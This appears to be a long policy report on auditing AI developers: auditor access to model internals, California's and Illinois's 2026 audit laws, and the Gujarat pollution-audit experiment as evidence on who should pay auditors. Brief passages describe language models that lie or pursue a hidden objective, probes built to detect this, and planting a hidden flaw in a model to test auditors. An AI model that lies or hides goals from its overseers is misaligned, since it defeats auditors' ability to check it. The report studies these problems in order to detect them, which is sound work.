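| Detect lies in a language model's replies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The first internal layer the probe received; queries and probe size helped modestly |

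The task in the middle row shows why inside access can be decisive. Suppose an auditor submits a loan application from a woman, and the developer suspects that the model discriminates. The developer secretly gives the model an otherwise identical application from a man and returns the result, "approve". The auditor cannot detect the switch from the answer, because the model could have approved the woman too. A raw score, such as 0.81, would not help much either.

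The early layers of the model helped most in the experiment, probably because they still contain most of the applicant's details. They process the application before the model has reduced it to a decision, whereas the layers near the output have lost much of this information. An auditor who sees the early layers' values can notice that they do not match a woman's application.

The developer in this example is only moderately dishonest, since the internal values it hands over are real but come from the wrong application. A more dishonest developer could invent them. An embedded evaluator who runs the model personally, and knows it is the model customers use, would not have to rely on the developer to supply real values from the right application.

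Measuring discrimination, by contrast, requires many tests. Suppose a hiring program selects 40% of men and 30% of women, and the auditor can test it with 50 applications from each group. The estimate of the ten-point gap will have a margin of error of about 19 points, which makes it nearly useless. With 5,000 applications from each group, the margin falls to about two points. An auditor in New York would therefore gain more from running thousands of test applications than from seeing the program's internal layers.

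More access is not always better for detecting lies. When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on kinds of lie that were not in the training data, adding layers did not always improve the results, though using a larger probe still helped. A likely reason is that a probe with more information can learn patterns specific to the lies it was trained on.

In a 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who can see a model's internal workings can attack it more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and retrain it to uncover hidden abilities. They also called for "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the results of the company's own tests.

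The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. In the experiments on switched responses and lies, probes did well only with access to more than a model's answers, as Casper and colleagues would expect. Goyal and colleagues add that the benefit of more access depends on the task and often shrinks after the first few steps. They also cite an earlier exercise in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data discovered the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

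The study is a limited guide to frontier audits. Two of its three tasks used small classifiers, and the models in the discrimination task had just five input features. The probes also learned from examples where the researchers knew the right answer, which a real auditor rarely knows. The paper acknowledges that better methods might achieve more with the same access.

The experiments also left out release records, incident reports and conversations with staff, which are the main reason for putting an evaluator inside a company, though according to the paper others could extend the method to documents and logs. A company might reasonably offer a fairness auditor 10,000 extra queries instead of the model's weights, but no number of queries would reveal that a manager had skipped a test. Goyal and colleagues describe a range of arrangements, from a few embedded evaluators with deep access to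 many outside auditors with less access but more independence. Using both seems sensible, because the more independent outside auditors could test claims that the embedded team had accepted.

### Who will write the rules

Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. OpenAI has since written principles for its own assessors, and the evaluators have written conditions for the companies. Both companies have promised, under the White House accord, to work on common standards. A shared standard would stop a developer from winning evaluators' approval by comparing itself with a more secretive rival. But if the companies write it alone, they are likely to choose redaction and access rules that suit them all.

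Some of the experts Reuters consulted thought that, without agreed standards and legislation, developers could dictate how outsiders examine them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei has since gone further towards legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, which proposes principles for AI laws and describes what Anthropic is doing voluntarily.

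The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports that the two companies came close to an agreement to test each other's models. A competitor has expertise that many outside assessors lack, and no wish to flatter. However, it could gain customers from a damaging report, and it would see technical details that the companies are trying to keep from each other. Both might also be lenient, since each would know that the other was about to report on its models.

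## American laws on AI auditors: California, Illinois and Congress

Three American states passed laws on outside assessors of AI in 2026. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. California will approve and register auditors but does not require companies to use one. Virginia ordered a study. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* presents all three laws as groundwork for auditing frontier models. The Coalition is a campaign group that advised on the Illinois bill and testified for the California bills.

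None of these schemes is running yet, so the enacted texts are the best evidence of what they will do. Summaries can mislead. For example, GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a page from a legislation-tracking service, opens by describing a new state commission, but the enacted law printed further down the page creates none.

### How California will choose its verification organisations

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 deals with independent verification organisations (IVOs), private assessors that the state selects and regulates. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for choosing them. The law sets no date for approving the first IVO.

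If the laboratory that tested the bank's chatbot wants to become an IVO, it will have to send the agency evidence of its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, and any documents the agency needs to check its claims. The agency must consider whether the laboratory can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. The agency can decide how much each of these points counts. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but may not accept terms that tie the payment to the result.

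The agency must also write a procedure for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. The procedure must take account of false statements in applications and audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, failure to follow appropriate standards, and any conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence. SB 813 sets no fines, so its only penalty is the loss of the state's approval.

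Companies will choose among the approved IVOs and pay them, much as companies in the EU choose and pay notified bodies, so a strict IVO could lose clients to a lenient one. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature, starting at least 12 months after its designation. The report covers the IVO's methods, changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence, and changes to the information in its application. It does not have to include how many companies the IVO assessed or how many passed, so the state might not notice if an IVO passes every company.

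AI companies will also have a say in the rules, because the agency must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. It must report the groups' findings to the Legislature. The agency should reuse existing auditing standards where practicable and accept reports that companies have commissioned for similar requirements. This will save companies money, and a developer might be able to use one audit in several states.

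### What a Californian audit is worth in court

SB 813 does not make audits compulsory. It expressly bars treating an audit, or the hiring of an IVO, as "a condition of developing, deploying, or operating" an AI system in California. It also contains no auditing standard, and only requires the agency to find existing ones and write criteria for choosing auditors. It is therefore premature to call the two laws the nation's first standards for independent audits of AI, as the governor's office did, according to Ramos.

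Under the law, if somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system, an auditor's examination of it under a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, so the court decides how much the audit matters. For example, if a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and a patient who follows the advice sues the developer, the developer can point to its audit as a sign of care. The patient's lawyers can reply that the auditor never tested advice on doses, or that the developer ignored the auditor's warnings.

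Earlier versions of the bill offered developers much more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the official digests of successive versions, shows that the Attorney General would originally have approved private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. They would have certified AI models and applications and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. The developer of a certified product would have had a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The court would have started by assuming that the medical chatbot's developer had been careful, and the patient would have had to produce evidence that it had not.

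That presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, since every certificate would have provided the same protection. Lawmakers were probably right to drop it, because nobody has yet shown that certified AI products cause less harm. But without it, developers have little legal reason to hire an IVO, so most of the demand will have to come from customers, insurers or other laws.

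Lawmakers dropped other parts too. Under a version from mid-2026, a new commission would have written two sets of standards, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. One would have covered compliance with California law. The other, for "advanced safety", would have recognised systems that went well beyond the legal minimum, so that a careful developer could prove it was better than its competitors. Lawmakers also removed a duty on IVOs to report every year on whether existing tests and safeguards were adequate, and under the final version IVOs have to report only on themselves.

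### The auditor registry

AB 1405 is the stricter of the two California laws. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency. A covered audit is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

This is narrower than the ban on any unregistered "AI audit" that the Transparency Coalition describes. Another Californian law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an auditor who checked whether a developer followed its framework would need to register. A red team that tried to extract bomb-making instructions from the developer's model probably would not, because it would be testing the model's behaviour rather than the company's legal controls. Much of the work of METR,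 AISI and the benchmark makers probably falls outside the registry for the same reason.

To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and supplies its contact details, its certifications, the Californian laws under which it works, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and its standard procedure. The procedure must refer to the standards it applies and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy or reliability of its methods. The agency publishes this information and gives the auditor a number.

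AB 1405 does not require auditors to pass an exam, and the agency does not have to check their skills before registering them. The law requires auditors to assign people who together have the knowledge to do the work, but the agency would normally learn of a failure to do so only after a complaint. Auditors must print their registration number on their advertisements, where buyers may mistake it for a mark of approval. The state's disclaimer that registration is not an endorsement appears on the agency's website, which buyers may never visit.

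The fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If the cost were $1 million a year and 20 auditors registered, the average fee could reach $50,000. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a university group might not.

### Who reads the report and who can complain

The report of a covered audit goes to the audited company. It must set out the scope, the results and the supporting evidence, describe whether the company followed its own safety rules, and suggest remedies where appropriate. It must also list anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access, such as incident records that the company withheld. AB 1405 does not require the auditor or the company to show the report to the state, customers or the public.

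This secrecy weakens enforcement, which will depend on complaints because AB 1405 provides for no routine inspections. New York City also relied on complaints when it enforced Local Law 144. Members of the public who have never seen an audit report will rarely know that it was careless. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may then investigate. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General or another authority, after giving the auditor written notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

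The auditor's staff are much better placed to complain. AB 1405 forbids auditors from punishing employees who report violations or using contracts to silence them. Auditors must also keep their reports and the supporting evidence for ten years, so an investigator could reconstruct an audit even years after the client had switched to another model.

AB 1405 requires accountants to register, but it treats those who follow their own professional rules as meeting its requirements on reports and independence. When the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The board can take away an accountant's licence, a much heavier penalty than removal from a registry, but it may know little about AI. A small evaluation group without accountants will have to meet AB 1405's own requirements,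 while its larger competitors can follow the accounting profession's rules instead.

### Illinois's yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a note from the law firm Skadden. Skadden calls Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers.

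The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Performing that many operations would take about four months on 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. OpenAI, Google and Meta are presumably covered. The company that sells the bank its chatbot is not covered if it only licenses somebody else's model. A developer that learned to train equally capable models with much less computing power could also fall outside the law.

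Each covered developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets the two conditions, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or even 2029.

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act. That section mainly requires the developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, when it applies safeguards, how it protects model weights from theft, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of using models internally. It covers only catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. These incidents must also involve weapons of mass destruction,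 a model escaping control, or serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight.

The Act's coverage of internal use is a strength, because models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack never reach the public. An Illinois auditor could ask whether the developer had followed its own rules on running and monitoring such models.

However, the developer sets those rules. Suppose one company promises to delay any model that gives a novice useful help with a biological weapon, while another promises to delay only a model that can design such a weapon by itself. Each could pass its audit by keeping its own promise, even if the second company released a model that the first would have delayed. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness. The Act also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework and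 a vague framework is harder to break.

### The auditor's independence and access

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois and California both accept this arrangement but limit it in different ways.

| Situation | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fee depends on the findings | Banned | General duty of independence applies | Banned |
| The auditor helped to build the controls under audit | Left to the agency's criteria | Banned | No specific rule |
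| A member of the audit team recently worked for the company | Left to the agency's criteria | Banned for 12 months if the job involved the matter under audit | No ban, but the report must disclose conflicts |
| A member of the audit team seeks a job at the company during the audit | Left to the agency's criteria | Banned | No ban, but the report must disclose conflicts |
| The auditor and the company have other financial ties | Left to the agency's criteria | Banned if they could reasonably be expected to affect independence | Banned if either has a "financial interest" in the other |

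AB 1405 has the most precise rules on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. AEF-1 required the evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic during the November assessment only to disclose them, while AB 1405 would have barred that evaluator from taking part in a covered audit. But it would have allowed the evaluator to begin such talks the day after the audit ended. An earlier version of the bill, as published by CalMatters, also banned evaluators from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but lawmakers removed that ban.

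Illinois does not define "financial interest". Shares in the developer would clearly count, but a large consulting contract or a business partnership, such as the one between Accenture and Anthropic, may or may not. The developer will be the first to judge what counts, when it chooses its auditor.

The Illinois auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. This is an advance, since METR had to negotiate for each set of transcripts at OpenAI. The Act does not mention staff interviews or a right to test models. The developer may make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These are sensible precautions against theft, but they could slow the work considerably if a developer applied them to every document.

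### What Illinois will publish

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, explain any important deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The report must also cover the method, the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, the names of the people involved and their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and explain each cut as far as those concerns allow. This gives the public much more information than California does. A bank could compare several developers' reports and see which auditors had found no problems at any of them.

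The developer sends the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency the same redacted audit report that the public sees, and officials who ask for access to the report also get it "with redactions". Yet the Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so it evidently thought officials might obtain one. The Attorney General could presumably demand the unredacted report in a lawsuit, but would first have to suspect a violation from a version with the evidence redacted.

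A developer that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. For a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and it is less than the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues estimate a high-assurance audit costs. A developer might sometimes save money by skipping the audit and paying the fine, though it would attract a lot of bad publicity and risk the higher penalty the next year. More realistically, it could buy a cheap, shallow audit, because the Act does not set a minimum depth or number of days.

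The Act sets no penalty for auditors. A firm that signed a careless report could still be sued or see its reputation suffer, but Illinois has no register of auditors from which to remove it.

### Whether there are enough auditors

A newspaper column on the Illinois law, reproduced by an accounting magazine, complained that the law requires an audit and "describes a profession that does not exist" (Bramwell 2026, in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*). The California Chamber of Commerce objected similarly to AB 1405. Its representative, Laura Bennett, told lawmakers that the bill was "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards and professional frameworks for judging auditors, Citizen Portal reports. She warned that a registry without clear standards would produce audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust".

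The objection has some force. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", American accountants' term for the rules on auditing company accounts. Frontier AI has no equivalent that most practitioners accept. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) called AI assurance fragmented and "largely ad hoc". The field lacks professional bodies, and the tests themselves are unreliable. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), Gueorguieva and colleagues write that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure.

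No state registers auditors yet, so there is no official count of qualified ones, but the staff numbers already mentioned allow a rough estimate. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took roughly half a person-year for a single question. An Illinois audit covers ten topics as well as the company's internal controls. If a thorough audit took five person-years and eight developers needed one, the audits would require 40 specialists. METR lists just over 30 staff and AVERI had money for 14, and both organizations also have other work.

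Forty specialists is a small number for a country with many thousands of AI engineers, so the shortage looks temporary if auditors can pay enough. It is harder to find people who understand frontier models but have no close ties to the few companies that build them.

Supporters of the laws reply that an early form of the profession already exists. BABL AI, which sells audits and supported AB 1405, points to the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, which its chief executive helped found. The Transparency Coalition's chief executive told the California committee that businesses could not work without audited accounts and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI.

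The comparison with accounting supports the critics' case as much as the supporters'. New York began licensing public accountants in 1896, and Congress did not require independent audits of companies selling shares to the public until 1933. AI auditors in Illinois will have had 18 months to organise themselves, compared with almost four decades for accountants.

The Illinois law does not require an established profession of AI auditors. An auditor qualifies by showing competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical knowledge of frontier safety. An accounting firm could examine the release records and hire specialists to judge the tests. Groups like METR had few clients for this work until developers began to invite them in, and a legal requirement gives new firms a reason to recruit and train staff. Early audits will probably be shallow, but published reports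 would let others judge how thorough they are.

California is preparing to approve AI auditors but will not require developers to hire them. Illinois will require audits without vetting who performs them. California's criteria happen to be due on the day Illinois's audits begin. If California finishes on time and approves IVOs quickly, a developer could choose one for its Illinois audit, though neither law requires it to. The public would then know that at least one government had looked at the auditor's qualifications.

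### Three ways an assessment law can fail

The Center for Democracy and Technology warned that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people, overlook the most important sources of risk, or neglect the harms that affect people most. It gave the example of Local Law 144, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

| Possible failure | California | Illinois |
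|---|---|---|
| Overlooking the most important sources of risk | Unclear until the agency writes its criteria | Covers internal use, stolen weights and loss of control, but the developer sets its own thresholds |
| Neglecting the harms that affect people most | Can cover any AI system, including those for hiring and lending, but only if the company wants an audit or another law requires one | Leaves out discrimination, bad advice and every other harm short of a catastrophe |
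| Protecting companies more than people | Lawmakers removed the presumption of reasonable care, but audit reports can stay secret | An audit gives no legal protection, but the developer chooses the auditor and redacts the report |

Illinois does better than California on the first and third points, mainly because its audits will take place and the public will be able to read part of the results, but it does badly on the second. A bank's customers are far more likely to be harmed by a wrong interest rate or a biased loan decision than by a biological weapon, and nothing in the Illinois audit would help them. The audit's narrow scope is defensible, since a catastrophe would be much worse and a few auditors cannot check everything, but it means that a good report does not show the product is good overall.

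California's laws could eventually help the bank's customers, because they apply to AI systems of every size. For now, the laws mostly prepare the state for later requirements. If California later required audits of lending software, for example, it would already have a register of auditors and rules on their independence.

### Virginia and Congress

Virginia's law, HB 797, requires only that the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science study the feasibility and effects of a framework for IVOs, according to PolicyRisk. The Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider a licensing bill in early 2027, but the commission could advise against one.

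Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. Two proposals were before lawmakers in 2026: the FRONTIER Act, which has been in the House of Representatives as H.R. 9925 since July, and a draft called the Great American AI Act. For the states, the main question is whether a federal law would set a minimum that they could exceed or replace their laws with a single national rule. A national rule would spare developers several overlapping audits, but if it required no audit, it could also cancel Illinois's audit requirement before the first report appeared.

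Illinois has already planned for a federal law that doesn't override its own. A developer may follow federal rules instead of the state's if the Illinois Emergency Management Agency finds them substantially equivalent or stricter. The federal rules must require both independent audits and incident reports. The White House accord would probably not qualify, because its promise of outside audits is not binding.

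On 24 September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts and based on consistent benchmarks, and for public findings after serious incidents. They also want the states to keep their ability to oversee the industry, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). Their request would give government experts a larger role in testing than California or Illinois does.

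After the November elections, Pritzker included a federal framework on AI in a 200-point agenda for the incoming Democratic Congress (Malevska, 2026, *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*). The new Congress meets in January 2027. Bills that the current Congress has not passed by then will lapse, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it. President Trump opposes new federal legislation on AI safety and could veto any bill they passed.

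## Who pays the auditor: a field experiment in Gujarat

California, Illinois, New York City and the EU let AI companies choose and pay their own auditors. Critics say this makes auditors lenient, but the claim is hard to test when nobody knows what an honest auditor would have found. Four economists tested it in a two-year experiment on auditors who measure factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

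### How factories bought their audits

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because the state regulator's inspections were not keeping pollution within the legal limits. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor every year. In the study, the auditors were private firms whose staff visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons. They measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

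Audit teams needed scientific qualifications, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban a firm that filed false reports. But the plant chose and paid the firm, and hardly anybody checked the readings. Plants that disclosed a price paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. At such low prices, many auditors could not have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and gave them only a cursory review.

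### The new system

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed this kind of audit. Most were textile factories. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, by lot |
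| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors knew of | 20% of readings, at random |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |

Engineering colleges made the repeat measurements. They arrived without warning, typically ten days after the auditor, and tested for the same pollutants at the same points in the plant. TÜV Rheinland, by contrast, had announced its visits to the breast-implant maker PIP. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

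### What the colleges found

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to take readings at a sample of plants in the old system, without telling the auditors. They could then compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

The legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the limit and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

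An honest auditor's reading could still differ from a college's, because pollution varies from day to day and plants knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run more cleanly for the visit. But random variation would not push so many readings to just below the limit. Plants in the new system also knew the date of the visit, yet their auditors' readings were much closer to the colleges'.

At plants in the old system, the colleges found 56% of readings across all pollutants within the limits, and auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The new system cut this excess by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting remained, especially for dust, where auditors still reported 39% of plants just below the limit, compared with the 14% the colleges found.

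In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the two years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when the pool paid than when the plant did, so the new system did not simply attract more honest firms.

### Cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). For organic waste, which uses up oxygen in rivers, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre at plants that discharged it without further treatment, compared with an average of 191 and a limit of 30.

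This result is less certain than the one about false reports. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.40, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

The way the regulator enforced its limits probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in less than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%. Honest reports therefore put the worst polluters at real risk of serious penalties but gave the others little reason to change.

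### Why the effects cannot be separated

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. They also thought some of the changes would fail on their own. If the plant still chose the auditor, audit firms would benefit from a reputation for leniency even if their fees came from a pool. If nobody repeated the measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the readings, or take a bribe from the plant.

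Two comparisons offer some clues about the separate effects. The pollution that auditors reported in the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus made them more accurate. Auditors in the old system also became more accurate soon after a college rechecked one of their plants. Neither comparison was randomized, so other changes could have contributed.

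The experiment is therefore good evidence for the whole package, but not for pooled payment alone. It also did not test a levy on industry, because the researchers raised the money for the pool. They tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

Research on other industries has found similar results. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji and colleagues, 2022) cites studies of car inspections in which owners who could choose their inspector favoured lenient ones.

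### The PCAOB

After Enron collapsed, the United States continued to have companies pay their own auditors, but Congress created a body to inspect those auditors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation established in 2002, decides which firms may audit listed companies, and it investigates those firms and can fine them. It inspects firms with at least 100 such clients every year and the others at least once every three years, and must publish its findings. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, had wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress required only a change of lead partner.

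A compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers funds the board. The fee comes to $306 million for 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has said that it "functions as a tax", King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) reports. So the inspectors have the pooled funding that the auditors lack. The board plans a budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That budget is 35 times what the US government gives its AI testing centre.

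PCAOB inspectors examine the work behind some of a firm's audits. They count an audit as seriously deficient if the firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. In its report on KPMG, the PCAOB (2026) found eight such audits out of 64, but it notes that the accounts may still be right.

| Year of inspection | Deficient audits at the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
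| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

The figures to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) gives the 2025 figure and the rates for the next two firms, BDO (34%) and Grant Thornton (33%). The PCAOB put the rate for all inspected firms at 39% in 2024, down from 46% the year before. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits inspected in 2025. The PCAOB chooses which audits to inspect, so these rates may not represent all audits.

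Inspection seems to help. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors open to PCAOB inspection did better work than foreign auditors it could not inspect. But after two decades of inspections, deficient audits are still common outside the largest firms.

Some of the Big Four's sudden improvement may also not be real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the fall from 20% to 8% at 1 in 14,000. The firms may have improved, but the SEC has also recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members and cut its budget and staff. Firms can also challenge draft findings in private, first before the board and then before the SEC. The post presents lax oversight as a speculative explanation, and the confidentiality rules make it hard for outsiders to check. Duflo and colleagues similarly worried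 that the colleges in Gujarat might in time start colluding with the auditors.

### Checking an AI auditor's answer

A college can check an audit by returning to the same chimney with the same instruments. Some AI audits are nearly as easy to check. Anyone with the data can recalculate an impact ratio for a hiring tool, and a second team can put the same questions to a stored copy of a model. But Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes update a model during an evaluation or switch to a weaker version when their servers are busy. Evaluators also often leave out details another team would need to repeat the test.

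Many of the most important conclusions have no agreed true value. If a second team had estimated the speed-up at Anthropic as 1.4 times, rather than METR's estimate of two times, nobody could tell which team deserved the accuracy bonus. A bonus for agreement would encourage evaluators to guess what the other team would report.

Repeat tests are also worst at catching missed weaknesses, the mistake a lenient auditor is most likely to make. If a red team gets a model to explain how to build a weapon, another team can confirm the finding by repeating the attack. But if both teams find nothing, they may have missed the same weakness.

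Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could ask a developer to train a model with a hidden flaw and include it among the models an auditor tests. The regulator would know about the flaw and could check whether the auditor reports it. But the auditor might recognise the planted model, and a deliberate flaw may be easier to find than an accidental one.

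The PCAOB's method suits AI better in one respect, because an inspector can judge whether an auditor gathered enough evidence without knowing the true answer. Brundage and colleagues propose an AI equivalent, which could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. They suggest that several governments appoint its board and that its money come from several sources, so that no one government or industry controls it, a risk illustrated by the recent changes at the PCAOB.

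### Proposals for paying AI auditors

Raji and colleagues drew on the Gujarat results and recommended that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them, to stop developers from shopping for a lax evaluator. Casper and colleagues also point out this danger. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests that auditors the developer did not select should test models before release.

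Brundage and colleagues list several sources of money for audits, including a levy on the industry, a pool run by a regulator, insurers and business customers. They recommend none yet because there is so little evidence, but they want progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. Anthropic still pays Accenture directly, saying no pooled fund exists.

The levy needed to fund audits would be modest. If eight developers each needed a $5 million audit every year, it would have to raise $40 million, about an eighth of the PCAOB's fee. Deciding who should control the money is harder. An industry body could steer work to lenient auditors. If a government controlled the pool, it could cut the budget when auditors embarrassed it.

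In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) propose a larger role for government. They compared nine auditing systems for high-risk industries and found that public bodies were more involved where the possible harm was greater and the information more sensitive. They did not measure which systems worked best. For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, and that private firms do much of the rest under public oversight. Public money and industry fees would pay for the work. They estimate that a public body in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff.

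Stein and colleagues also suggest appointing private auditors from a pool. This resembles Gujarat's lottery, except that the choice would depend on expertise. A pure lottery could send a team without biologists to judge whether a model helps people make viruses. Drawing only from qualified teams would solve that, but if just two teams qualify and one is ruled out because it recently hired from the developer, one team is left and there is no lottery to hold.

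Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits that found auditors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. But an auditor also needs time to understand a complicated company. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. A three-year term with no renewal would give an AI auditor time to learn without having to please the developer to keep the work.

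The developers' strongest objection is about secrecy, since each new auditor exposes the company's methods to more people, who may be assigned to a competitor in the next draw. Developers could reasonably ask for security checks, audits on their own premises and a right to reject auditors, limited so that they can't go back to choosing their own.

A pool would also leave evaluators dependent on developers for access, as METR was at OpenAI even though it took no fee. Gujarat's plants risked closure if they submitted no audit, so they had a strong reason to let in whichever auditor they were randomly assigned. Most AI developers can still refuse an evaluator they dislike.
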